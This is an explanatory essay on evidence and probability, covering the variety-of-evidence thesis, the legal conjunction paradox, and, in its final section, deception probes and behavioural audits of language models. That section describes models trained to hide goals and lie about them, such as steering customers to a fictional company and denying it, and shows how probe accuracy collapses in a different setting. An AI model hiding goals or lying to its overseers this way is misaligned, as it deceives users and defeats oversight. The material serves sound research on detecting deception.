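[r + (1 − r)a²] / [(1 − r)a²]

With two separate instruments that are sound or faulty independently of each other, each positive reading has its own ratio, and we multiply them:

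([r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a])²

If r and a are both 0.2, two agreeing readings from one instrument have a likelihood ratio of 0.232 / 0.032, or 7.25. Agreeing readings from two instruments have a ratio of (0.36 / 0.16)², or 5.06. The less varied evidence is stronger, although a single reading has the same ratio of 2.25 in both cases.

The reason is that a second positive reading from the same instrument is also evidence that the instrument is sound. If we start with even odds on the hypothesis, the chance that the instrument is sound is 38% after one positive reading and 76% after two, because a faulty instrument seldom gives two positive readings by chance. With two instruments, the chance that a given one is sound rises only to 46%. Their readings are independent given the hypothesis, but each is weaker evidence about whether the other instrument works.

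A first positive reading raises the probability of a second from 36% to 64% if the hypothesis is true, and from 16% to 20% if it is false. The probability grows by a larger factor when the hypothesis is true, as in the earlier examples where dependence helped.

To find out when this happens in general, we can rewrite the two ratios as 1 + r / [(1 − r)a²] and (1 + r / [(1 − r)a])². Expanding the square and simplifying shows that one instrument used twice gives the higher ratio exactly when:

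r + a − ra < 1/2

The left side is the probability that an instrument gives a positive reading when the hypothesis is true, either because it is sound (r) or because it is faulty and guesses "positive" ((1 − r)a). The counterexample therefore works only if the instrument misses a true hypothesis more than half the time. With r = 0.6 and a = 0.2, two instruments are better, with a likelihood ratio of about 72 against 38.5 for one instrument used twice.

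### Instruments that repeat their mistakes

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that faulty scientific methods rarely give a new random answer each time they are used. An economist who calculates the same correlation twice from the same data will get the same answer, even if the correlation is a poor guide to what causes unemployment, so repeating the calculation could only expose a fault in the software.

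He gives a physical example too. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, which are very light subatomic particles, seemed to have travelled faster than light. Critics suspected that the experiment's clocks were out of step. Running the same experiment again would have done little to convince them, because the same fault would have produced the same result. A second group, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so a defect in OPERA's detector could not affect its measurement. (A fault in the beam could still have misled both groups.)

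Claveau therefore changed one assumption, giving a faulty instrument a fixed bias. With probability a it always gives a positive reading, and otherwise it always gives a negative one. A second reading from the same instrument then always matches the first, so it adds nothing. The table compares the possible second readings when r and a are both 0.2 and the first reading was positive.

| Source of the second reading | Chance that it is positive if the hypothesis is true | Chance that it is positive if the hypothesis is false | Ratio of two positives |
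|---|---|---|---|
| A separate instrument | 36% | 16% | 5.06 |
| The same instrument, which guesses afresh if faulty | 64% | 20% | 7.25 |
| The same instrument, which has a fixed bias if faulty | 100% | 100% | 2.25 |

With a fixed bias, two separate instruments always give stronger evidence than one used twice, as long as there is some chance that they are sound. The counterexample is also fragile at these values. If a faulty instrument repeats its previous reading more than about 13% of the time and otherwise gives a new random reading, two instruments are already better.

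Claveau considers only faulty instruments whose readings are worthless. This leaves out an important kind of error, because a biased instrument can still be informative. If a clock is always late by a known amount, for example, we can correct its readings.

Claveau then extended the model to instruments that share some but not all of their possible faults. In this version, more independence can weaken the evidence, and a second positive reading can even count against the hypothesis. This happens only when an instrument has less than about an 18% chance of being sound. But his measure of partial independence can give impossible probabilities. If r is 0.01, a is 0.7 and the degree of independence is 0.1 on his scale from 0 to 1, a second positive reading does count against the hypothesis, but the same formula gives a probability of about −0.3% that the first instrument is sound and the second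 is biased towards positive readings.

The model of a witness who sometimes copies another gives a more consistent way to describe partial independence. Suppose the second instrument shares the first one's condition with probability c and otherwise has its own. If faulty instruments have a fixed bias, lowering c always makes two positive readings stronger evidence. When r and a are both 0.2, the likelihood ratio for two positive readings rises from 2.25 at c = 1 to 2.64 at c = 0.5 and 5.06 at c = 0.

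Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, argue that the value of consistent results depends on how we model reliability and unreliability. Their fuller paper, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), allows sound instruments to make random errors and biased ones to vary in their readings. Suppose a sound instrument gives a positive reading 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false, while a biased one does so 95% and 80% of the time. If 80% of instruments are sound, two positive readings have a likelihood ratio of 14.4 when they come from separate instruments and 6.1 when they come from one instrument used twice.

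The order can still reverse. If only 20% are sound, and the others give a positive reading 20% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 15% when it is false, one instrument used twice gives 9.7 and two different instruments give 5.9. As in the original counterexample, faulty instruments seldom give positive readings, so a second positive from the same instrument is good evidence that it works. A different instrument is the better choice if the likely fault produces false alarms most of the time.

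### Testing a different prediction

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish evidence that comes from different sources from evidence that tests different consequences of a hypothesis. They keep the assumption that faulty sources have a fixed bias, and find that using separate sources is always at least as good as using a single one when the sources are fully independent and all else is equal. Testing a different consequence is not always better than testing the same one again.

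Suppose a disease causes each of two antibodies in 30% of patients, while 10% of healthy people have each of them. The antibodies occur independently among patients and among healthy people. A hospital has one machine that can test for both, with an 80% chance of being sound. If it is faulty, it is equally likely to be stuck on positive or on negative. A positive result for the first antibody has a likelihood ratio of 1.89. Repeating that test adds nothing, since the machine will give the same result again. But if the doctor tests for the second antibody and gets another positive, the joint likelihood ratio *falls* to 1.59.

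Even a patient with the disease has only a 9% chance of having both antibodies, but a machine stuck on positive always reports both. The second positive therefore raises the probability that the machine is faulty. Using a separate machine for each antibody would remove most of this problem, and two positives would then have a joint ratio of 3.57.

The machine in this example is probably sound, so the failure doesn't depend on very unreliable sources, although Claveau had earlier suggested it might. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. The exception arises here because the doctor asked a different question, but the same fault could affect both answers.

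### Ruling out another explanation

These models all treat variety as a kind of independence. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach (2018) uses the history of Brownian movement to argue that this is a mistake.

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water. He first suspected that something peculiar to this pollen was the cause, but the pollen of other plants moved too. He considered other explanations, including a sexual drive in pollen and a vital force in organic matter. Then he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and those also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. According to a passage from Perrin in *Jean Perrin (1870-1942)*, a priest named Delsaulx had argued by about 1880 that such a general phenomenon must come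 from a general property of matter, and that the internal motions of heat could explain it.

Most of these experiments were very similar. If Brown had learned that the way he suspended the pollen grains had misled him, he would have had good reason to doubt the mineral experiment too, so the two were not very different by the standard of independent faults. Schupbach answers that they only needed to differ in a way that mattered to a rival explanation. A new method adds support when the favoured hypothesis would explain getting the same result again and a surviving rival would explain *not* getting it.

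Suppose someone gives a probability of 10% to the explanation that the liquid contains invisible movements, and 30% to each of three rivals. All four predict motion in *Clarkia* pollen. The first predicts motion in every test, but under each rival, motion has only a 5% chance in any test where that rival's supposed cause is absent.

| Material that moves | Rival newly put in doubt | Probability of movements in the liquid |
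|---|---|---|
| *Clarkia* pollen | None | 10% |
| Pollen of other plants | Something peculiar to *Clarkia* pollen | 14% |
| Other organic matter | A sexual drive in pollen | 24% |
| Powdered minerals | A vital force in organic matter | 86% |

If Brown had instead kept testing more kinds of pollen, the probability would have stayed at about 14%, because the other two rivals also predict that every kind of pollen moves. The mineral test has a likelihood ratio of 20 given the earlier results.

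Schupbach makes "would explain" precise with a measure that he developed with Jan Sprenger. The power of a hypothesis h to explain a result e is:

[P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not-e)]

Explanatory power ranges from −1 to 1. Just before the mineral test, invisible movements in the liquid have a power of 1 to explain motion in the minerals, because seeing no motion would have ruled out such movements. A vital force has a power of 0.76 to explain the absence of motion.

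This account fits the chain rule for joint evidence. To estimate how probable the second result is if the hypothesis is false, we have to ask which rival hypotheses could explain the first result and what each predicts for the second. Schupbach is right that two methods can be far from independent and still together provide strong support, but this is consistent with the probability calculations in the earlier examples.

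The same question explains why Claveau disagrees with Bovens and Hartmann. After one positive reading, a likely rival explanation is that the instrument is faulty. If a faulty instrument gives a new random reading each time, its next reading will probably be negative, so using it again is a useful test. If it has a fixed bias, it will give another positive reading, and only a different instrument can test the first result. Whether a second use counts as varied evidence therefore depends on the kind of fault we suspect.

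The account helps only with rivals that someone has thought of, or that a new method happens to rule out anyway. Brown's experiments with pollen and minerals could not test an explanation that predicted motion in every material, such as currents caused by the lighting. Later experimenters had to vary the lighting to test that. *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* points out that the philosopher Paul Horwich's earlier proposal to define variety by the elimination of rivals supports the variety-of-evidence thesis only within a relatively narrow domain. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the "methods" are theoretical models that share a conclusion. Two models of predators and prey may agree because both leave out the same feature of real animals, and a third model that also leaves it out won't reveal the omission.

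Biologists faced a similar problem with mesosomes, bag-shaped membranes that appeared in early electron microscope images of bacteria. When biologists prepared the samples in different ways, they saw mesosomes only with some preparations, and concluded that the preparation had created them. If they had used a second microscope but prepared the samples as before, they would probably have seen the mesosomes again.

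## Two elements of a civil claim: the conjunction paradox

Perrin's thirteen values were all evidence about one question. A court often has to settle several questions before a claimant can win, and the answers combine by a different rule. Suppose a woman sues another driver for negligence after a crash. To win, she must show that he drove without reasonable care (carelessness) and that the crash caused her neck injury (causation). The usual civil standard is the preponderance of the evidence, or balance of probabilities, which many lawyers and philosophers read as a probability of more than 0.5. The court assigns a probability of 0.7 to carelessness and the same to causation.

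She seems to have proved each element. But if the elements are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so her whole claim is slightly more likely to be false than true. With three independent elements at 0.6 each, the probability of the whole claim would be only 0.216. This is the conjunction paradox. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, credit the legal scholar Laurence Tribe with an early version in 1971, but the long debate began with L. Jonathan Cohen, who used the paradox in his 1977 argument against using probability in court.

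Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018), in *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, see good reasons to think that every common law system accepts a conjunction principle. Under this principle, a party that separately establishes A and B on the balance of probabilities has also established A-and-B. Any probability threshold below 1, including 0.5, violates the principle. For example, two independent elements with a probability of 0.91 each pass a threshold of 0.9, but the probability that both are true is about 0.83.

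### How far dependence helps

Carelessness and causation are probably not independent. Careless drivers tend to hit other cars harder, and harder crashes cause more injuries. If the probability of causation given carelessness is 0.9, the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, and the woman wins. The table shows 1,000 claims like hers under each assumption.

| What happened | Elements independent | Causation 90% likely given carelessness |
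|---|---|---|
| Careless driver, and the crash caused the injury | 490 | 630 |
| Careless driver, but the crash did not cause the injury | 210 | 70 |
| Careful driver, but the crash caused the injury | 210 | 70 |
| Careful driver, and the crash did not cause the injury | 90 | 230 |

In both columns, each element is true in 700 cases. From that alone, we know only that both are true in 400 to 700 cases. A court that didn't know how the elements depend on each other could be sure that the probability of the whole claim was above 0.5 only if the probabilities of the two elements added up to more than 1.5.

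Schwartz and Sober think that writers on the paradox assume independence far too readily. Evidence law admits a fact only if it changes the probability of another fact that matters, so the facts in a well-presented case nearly always depend on one another. In their example, fault is 95% likely given causation, so causation needs a probability of just over 0.526 for the whole claim to pass 0.5, hardly more than it would need alone.

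Some elements even imply others. Courts usually want to know whether the defendant's *carelessness* caused the harm, which it can't have done unless he was careless. If the court gave a probability of 0.7 to the statement that his carelessness caused the harm, the whole claim would also have a probability of 0.7, and there would be no paradox. So whether there is a paradox depends on what each 0.7 refers to.

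But some claims do have independent elements. Suppose a pedestrian sues a delivery company and must show that the driver was careless and that he worked for the company. Learning that he was careless has almost no effect on the probability that he worked for the company. If each element has a probability of 0.7, the probability of both is again 0.49. Schwartz and Sober mention this kind of case, and doubt that it is wrong for a defendant to win when both elements are seriously uncertain. They accept that dependence narrows the gap without closing it.

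### Joining hypotheses and joining evidence

The result can look odd after so many examples in which a second witness raised the probability. Suppose the probability that the driver was careless starts at 0.5, and one witness's testimony raises it to 0.7. If a second, equally good and independent witness also says that the driver was careless, multiplying the likelihood ratios raises the probability to 0.84. If the second witness instead testifies about causation, and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability that both elements are true is 0.49.

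The first case combines two pieces of evidence for one hypothesis, which can make that hypothesis more probable. The second case combines hypotheses as well as evidence. As with the detective's belief in a twin, adding a claim can never make the combined hypothesis more probable than the original one on the same evidence.

Either side can easily apply the wrong rule. A defence lawyer who multiplied 0.7 by 0.7 when both witnesses had testified to carelessness would make a fairly strong case look like a losing one. A claimant's lawyer might make the opposite mistake and call the case well corroborated because two witnesses support it, when each supports a different element.

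Dawid, the statistician from Sally Clark's appeal, combined the two operations in "The Difficulty about Conjunction" (1987). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that several independent testimonies together give more support than any one of them, if we measure support by likelihood ratios rather than final probabilities. Following the whole claim through the trial shows the effect. Here both elements start at 0.5, and everything is independent.

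| Evidence so far | Carelessness | Causation | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Testimony about carelessness | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Testimony about carelessness and testimony about causation | 70% | 70% | 49% |

Both witnesses help the claimant. Her claim started at 25% because it requires two things to be true, and the testimony almost doubled that, to 49%. The testimony about carelessness alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 as evidence for the whole claim, and the two testimonies together have a ratio of 2.9. This large increase may be why people feel that a claimant with a good witness on each point has a strong case. Dawid's calculation leaves open whether she should win with a claim that is 49% likely to be true.

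### Applying the standard to the whole claim

The most direct answer is that she should lose. Schwartz and Sober defend this answer, building on a short argument that the law professor Dale Nance made in 1986. The contradiction arises only when we add two legal rules to probability theory, that a claimant wins *if* she proves each element and that she wins *only if* she proves the whole claim. If we drop the first rule, the paradox goes away.

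Proving each element then becomes necessary but not sufficient. Asking jurors about the elements one at a time is still useful, because the whole claim can't be more probable than its least probable element. A jury that finds causation improbable can reject the claim without going further. Schwartz and Sober call this an "entailment check", which can show that a claim fails but not that it succeeds.

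Schwartz and Sober read model jury instructions from 55 American jurisdictions to find out whether courts follow the rule behind the paradox. They found 47 sets for civil cases and 45 for criminal ones. Only 11 of the civil sets and 15 of the criminal sets reproduce the problem by directing the jury to find for the claimant or the prosecution once each element meets the standard. In the District of Columbia, for example, the civil instructions first require a party to prove its claim, then require a verdict for the plaintiff if she proves each element.

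These counts depend partly on how one reads "each", "every" and "all", which scholars dispute. Some civil courts also use special verdict forms, which ask the jury a yes-or-no question about each element. Jurors who answer yes to every question cannot easily find for the defendant, even if they doubt that all their answers are correct. The problem may therefore be more widespread than the instructions suggest.

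The criminal figures are more worrying. If proof beyond a reasonable doubt means a probability above 0.9, and each of three independent elements only just meets that standard, there is still about a 27% chance that the defendant is not guilty as charged.

Many writers think the whole-claim rule asks too much of claimants. With four equally probable, independent elements, a claimant would need more than 0.84 on each to reach 0.5 overall. But testing each element separately makes the verdict depend on how lawyers divide the claim. Textbooks divide negligence into two, three or four elements without changing the evidence required. The woman in the crash case would win if the court asked her to prove carelessness and causation separately, but lose on the same evidence if it asked her to prove the single proposition that both were true. The whole-claim rule gives the same verdict either way, which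 seems to me to matter more than the heavier burden on claimants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a holistic version of this approach, which assesses the complete claim against all the evidence without multiplying separate verdicts on the elements. Unusually, it appeals to both defenders and opponents of using probability in court. Jurors may already work this way. Schwartz and Sober cite the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who found that jurors make sense of evidence by building a story of what happened. If jurors judge the story first and then decide the elements to match, the paradox would seldom affect a verdict. Schwartz and Sober know of no study showing that undeserving claimants win because of it.

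### Comparing specific stories

A second group of scholars would let the woman win at 0.49. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, treats the civil standard as a ratio between the probabilities of the two sides' stories, with no fixed threshold of 0.5. As Stefaniak and Urbaniak present his argument, if wrongly finding for the claimant is as bad as wrongly finding for the defendant, a court that wants to minimise expected loss should choose the more probable story.

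Cheng then points out that the defendant's story could be any of the last three rows in the table of 1,000 claims, rather than a bare denial. If the elements are independent, the claimant's story is true in 490 cases and the rival stories in 210, 210 and 90, so hers is more probable than any one of them. In general, if each of two independent elements is more probable than its denial, replacing either one with its denial makes the story less probable.

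The method works only if the elements are independent, or at least don't tend to exclude each other. Suppose each element has a probability of 0.55, but the probability that both are true is only 0.20. The story of a careless driver who caused no injury then has a probability of 0.35, which is higher than the 0.20 for the claimant's story.

Urbaniak raised a more basic objection in 2019. Cheng compares the claimant's story with each of three alternatives separately, but not with all three together, which have a combined probability of 0.51. The argument from costs supports Urbaniak, because if the driver is not liable, a finding against him is a mistake whichever of the three stories is true. The court should therefore add up their probabilities before comparing. With three independent elements at 0.6, the claimant's story has a probability of 0.216 and its best rival has 0.144. Under Cheng's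 rule, the court finds for the claimant, and in 1,000 such cases it would be wrong 784 times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Cheng and Michael Pardo that a threshold of 0.5 minimises the expected rate of wrong decisions.

Comparing specific stories is harmless when the defendant commits to one. If he admits that the crash caused the injury and denies only that he was careless, the plaintiff has one element left to prove, so there is no conjunction.

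Pardo and Ronald Allen, both law professors, developed a related account called relative plausibility, which they present as an alternative to probability. A fact-finder compares the parties' explanations by how coherent and simple they are and how much of the evidence they cover. In a civil case, the more plausible explanation wins. This account describes many trials well, since the parties usually tell competing stories.

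But a defendant doesn't have to tell a story. Schwartz and Sober describe a drug company that answers a claim about a stroke by saying that nobody knows what caused it. That answer covers every explanation except the claimant's, so the jury has to compare the claim with its denial, as under the 0.5 rule. Allen and Pardo let fact-finders consider explanations that neither side offered, but the more of these a jury adds to the defendant's side, the closer the method comes to the threshold it was meant to replace. In a later reply, *What is Relative Plausibility?*, Schwartz and Sober repeat that the theory does not avoid the conjunction problem.

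Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, argues that the two sides are compatible. Relative plausibility describes the task of comparing explanations, and probability gives one way to do it. He shows that if judgements of plausibility meet some basic consistency requirements, relative plausibility becomes posterior odds. That may well be right, but it leaves open which odds to use. The odds of the woman's claim are 7 to 3 when compared with the story that a careful driver caused the injury, but 49 to 51 when compared with the denial of her claim. Lazic asks the defence for a specific alternative rather than simply "not guilty", which favours the first comparison.

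Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof*, also defends probabilistic standards against Allen and Pardo. He offers a reading of these standards that he thinks avoids both the conjunction paradox and their objections that such standards are subjective and not comparative.

### A threshold for the likelihood ratio

Dawid's analysis suggests setting the standard as a likelihood ratio instead. In the trial that raises the probability of the woman's claim from 25% to 49%, each testimony has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 for its own element, and the two together have a ratio of 2.9 for the whole claim. If the law required a ratio above 2, she would meet the standard on each element and on the whole claim.

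Urbaniak showed, however, that the combined ratio can be lower than one of the separate ones. Suppose one witness raises the probability of carelessness from 0.5 to 0.9, a ratio of 9, and another raises that of causation only from 0.5 to 0.6, a ratio of 1.5. The probability of the whole claim rises from 0.25 to 0.54, a ratio of 3.5, so the strong evidence for carelessness does not make an equally strong case for liability. Dawid's remark still holds if we measure every ratio against the whole claim, because the first testimony alone then has a ratio of only 2.5.

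The combined ratio of 3.5 is still higher than the weaker of the two individual ratios. This is always the case if each testimony depends only on whether its own element is true. Two testimonies that each pass a fixed threshold then also pass it together, so the conjunction principle holds.

Evidence that bears on both elements at once can break it. Suppose that, in 1,000 claims, both elements are true in 100, only carelessness in 200, only causation in 200, and neither in 500. A reliable witness remembers two crashes that morning. In one, a careless driver bumped a car harmlessly, and in the other, a careful driver hit a car hard enough to injure someone. She can't say which crash involved the claimant. Her testimony raises the probability of each element from 30% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of 2.3, but shows that the claim is false.

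The same witness raises a problem for a proposal by the philosopher David Miller. As Stefaniak and Urbaniak report it, he would replace the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence with the probability of *not* getting the evidence if the hypothesis is false. He stated without proof that if two elements each score higher than their denials on this measure, so does their conjunction. But an element scores higher than its denial exactly when its likelihood ratio is above 1. Here both elements have likelihood ratios above 1, yet they can't both be true.

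Another difficulty, whatever the example, is that the ratio a claim needs depends on its prior. An element that starts at 50% needs a ratio above 1 to exceed a probability of 0.5. A claim that starts at 25% needs a ratio above 3, and the woman's evidence has a ratio of 2.9, which is too low. If the court adjusts the threshold to the prior so that it always corresponds to a probability of 0.5, the paradox returns. If the court keeps the threshold fixed, it no longer requires a winning claim to be more probable than not.

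Under the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's rule, the threshold varies. The court finds for the claimant if the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against the claim, multiplied by the loss from a wrong finding and divided by the gain from a right one. If the loss and the gain are equal, this is equivalent to the 0.5 rule. Stefaniak and Urbaniak see no reason why Kaplow couldn't handle the paradox as Cheng does, but then the solution would come from comparing specific stories, not from using likelihood ratios.

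### Proof one element at a time

A court could also, for practical reasons, keep the rule that proving each element is enough and accept the consequences. A list of elements makes sure that the claimant's story is one for which the law provides a remedy, and answering separate questions is simpler than judging how the answers depend on one another. Schwartz and Sober themselves warn against rewriting jury instructions before anyone has studied the effects. If juries favoured defendants too much, a rule that helps claimants might correct for it. But claimants' lawyers often complain that long verdict forms confuse jurors and help the defence.

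How much accuracy this rule loses depends on the case. In 1,000 claims with two independent elements, each with a probability of 0.7, finding for every claimant produces 510 mistakes and finding for every defendant produces 490. Practical convenience could easily outweigh a difference of 20. If both probabilities are only just above 0.5, finding for every claimant produces about 750 mistakes and finding for every defendant about 250.

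Kevin Clermont, another law professor, defends the element-by-element result with fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to a degree and a conjunction is as true as its least true part. A claimant with 0.7 for fault and 0.6 for causation would then have 0.6 for the whole claim. This makes sense for vague questions, such as whether driving at a certain speed in light rain counts as careless. Schwartz and Sober doubt that it works for uncertainty about what happened. When two fair coins are tossed, each has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, but both land heads only a quarter of the time. In Clermont (2018), *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, the fact-finder starts with no belief either way, and imperfect evidence leaves much of their belief uncommitted. This departs from probability, in which any belief not assigned to a claim must go to its denial.

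Other critics deny that legal proof is a matter of reaching a certain probability. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner holds that a standard of proof should require the evidence to rule out every relevant possibility of error, however improbable. This view explains the conjunction principle rather well. A claim can be false only if one of its elements is false, so evidence that rules out every relevant possibility of error for each element also does so for the whole claim.

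The critics can also point to cases where a probability above the threshold seems insufficient. In Cohen's best-known example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid. A spectator chosen at random has a 0.501 probability of being a gatecrasher, but few people would make him pay damages on that basis. A defender of the threshold has to explain why the claim against him fails or accept that it succeeds. *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions* (2020) complicates the example by arguing that a verdict becomes harder to resist as different kinds of statistical evidence accumulate against the same person.

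The drawback of the conjunction principle is clearest in Martin Smith's *Risky Belief*, which defends a similar principle for belief in general. It argues that someone who is justified in believing each of two things is justified in believing both. Smith accepts that a person can therefore be justified in believing something that is probably false. For example, ten independent beliefs that are each 90% likely to be true have only about a 35% chance of all being true. This may be acceptable in a theory of belief, but a defendant who has to pay damages because of ten such findings has good reason to object.

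## A probe finding and elicited behaviour in a language model

A positive probe result and a positive behavioural test may not be about the same thing. Similarly, two good witnesses may not win a civil claim if each testifies about a different element. A probe usually classifies one response, while a behavioural test records what a model did in an invented situation. A developer wants to know whether the model is inclined to deceive the people it works for, and neither result shows this directly.

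### Training a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token by a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations for one token at one layer, and training sets the weights and the constant b. Logistic regression, a common choice, sets them so that 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) is close to 1 for examples labelled deceptive and close to 0 for examples labelled honest.

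Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a well-known deception probe of this kind in 2025. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt it in *Did you lie?* (2026). They put the same simple factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. They then cut off the last five words and trained the probe on the activations of the last five remaining tokens. Since the statement is the same both times, the probe can only learn what the instruction changes.

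To score a new response, they average the probe's score over the tokens of the model's answer, leaving out any written reasoning. They set a threshold so that 1% of the model's answers to ordinary requests, taken from a dataset called Alpaca, score above it.

Other probes rely on a follow-up question. Cooney and colleagues trained one on the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?". In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) often write both the question and the answer. They add "Did you respond truthfully?" to the conversation, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and take the difference between the probe's two scores. This removes anything about the conversation that shifts both scores equally. They trained their probes on 152,980 conversations from a dataset in which half contain a statement that the model believes to be false. Their best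 probes combine several layers and many tokens, so they are no longer linear.

When a probe is trained on equal numbers of deceptive and non-deceptive responses, its output reflects those even prior odds. If the probe is well calibrated and gives a 90% probability that a response is deceptive, the likelihood ratio is 9. Where only 2% of responses are deceptive, that ratio gives a probability of about 16%.

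### Bringing out a behaviour

A behavioural test needs a situation in which a model with the suspected tendency would act differently from one without it. To test for lying, researchers also have to find out what the model believes, so they usually question it in a neutral setting first. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the questions it always answered the same way. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, they counted the response as deceptive.

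How strongly a scenario pushes the model to lie greatly affects what the test shows. Some of the tests that Cooney and colleagues use simply instruct the model to lie, which shows that it can lie and follows instructions. A test of a tendency to lie has to leave the model a choice. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a scenario in which the model plays a trading bot and receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it makes the trade, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model has not been told to lie.

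Often an auditor doesn't know what tendency to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator talks to each model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator can also use tools such as prefilling, where it writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Another tool, user persona sampling, introduced by Marks and colleagues in 2025, has the model write the *user's* next message, which may reveal something the model would withhold as the assistant.

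Sheshadri and colleagues also checked that their training had worked. For each model, they generated 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and counted how many responses a classifier scored at least 5 out of 10 for showing it. They compared this count with the original model's. Developers need a comparison like this for any behavioural test, because an ordinary model will sometimes flatter people too.

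### Turning published rates into likelihood ratios

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%, which gives a positive result a likelihood ratio of at least 96. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses, and the ratio fell to about 73.

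This correction matters less than a small error in the false-positive rate would. If the prior probability of deception is 2%, a positive result raises it to 66% on the original figures and to 60% on the corrected ones. If the sensitivity were 96% but the true false-positive rate were 3%, the ratio would be 32 and the probability would be 40%.

The false-positive rate is also the figure most likely to have been measured on text unlike the audit's. A threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests may flag a much larger share of honest answers in an audit, where someone presses the model about secrets and broken rules.

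Many papers report neither rate and give only the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful probe. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests AI agents that use tools, describes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detects 56.8% of positive cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. Dividing each detection rate by its false-positive rate gives ratios of 28 and 19, so a positive at the stricter threshold would be weaker evidence.

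Even those ratios may be too high. The sensitivity is measured over whole trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task), while the false-positive rate is measured over single turns. If one flagged turn is enough to flag a trajectory, and each turn in an honest ten-turn trajectory has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the probe will flag 18% of honest trajectories. The ratio would then be about 3.

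Cooney and colleagues mostly report balanced accuracy, the average of the sensitivity and the proportion of honest responses that the detector doesn't flag. This doesn't determine the likelihood ratio either. A balanced accuracy of 0.85 could mean a sensitivity of 71% with 1% false positives, a ratio of 71, or a sensitivity of 90% with 20% false positives, a ratio of 4.5.

### A change of setting

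Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% on its makers' data, but 60% and 10% on the conversations in an audit. The likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 95 to 6. Most of this drop comes from the extra false positives, since a sensitivity of 60% with a false-positive rate of 1% would still give a ratio of 60.

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured an even larger fall. They trained a model to steer business customers who asked about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny this if asked. With free-tier customers, the model behaves as it did before the training. Its system prompt, a set of standing instructions, identifies each customer as business or free-tier. The probe caught 94% of the false denials when a business customer asked about the hidden goal, but flagged only 2% of the same denials when a free-tier customer asked,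 no more than its false-positive rate.

| Probe and setting | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Ratio of a positive | Ratio of a negative | Probability after a positive, from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, as published | 96% | 1% | 96 | 0.04 | 66% |
| The same, as corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 0.27 | 60% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, business customer | 94% | 2% | 47 | 0.06 | 49% |
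| Hollinsworth and colleagues, free customer | 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| Illustrative, makers' data | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 | 66% |
| Illustrative, audit | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 | 11% |

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate persona for free customers, and that this persona may not "believe" it has a hidden goal. If so, the probe was right about the response, because the denial was not a knowing falsehood. But a developer who questioned the model only as a free customer might take a row of negative results as reassurance, when at this threshold they are no evidence at all about how the model treats businesses. (The score itself still contains some information, with an AUROC of 0.75.)

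The type of lie matters as well. In 2025 Kretschmar and colleagues assembled Liars' Bench, a collection of tests in which models lie for different reasons and about different things. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on one set of lies and ran them on four of its tests. These are the AUROCs for a logistic probe about two thirds of the way through one model's layers, beside those for a probe trained on half of each test and scored on the other half:

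| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, because it has to convince the user, for instance, that it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question with dangerous uses | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

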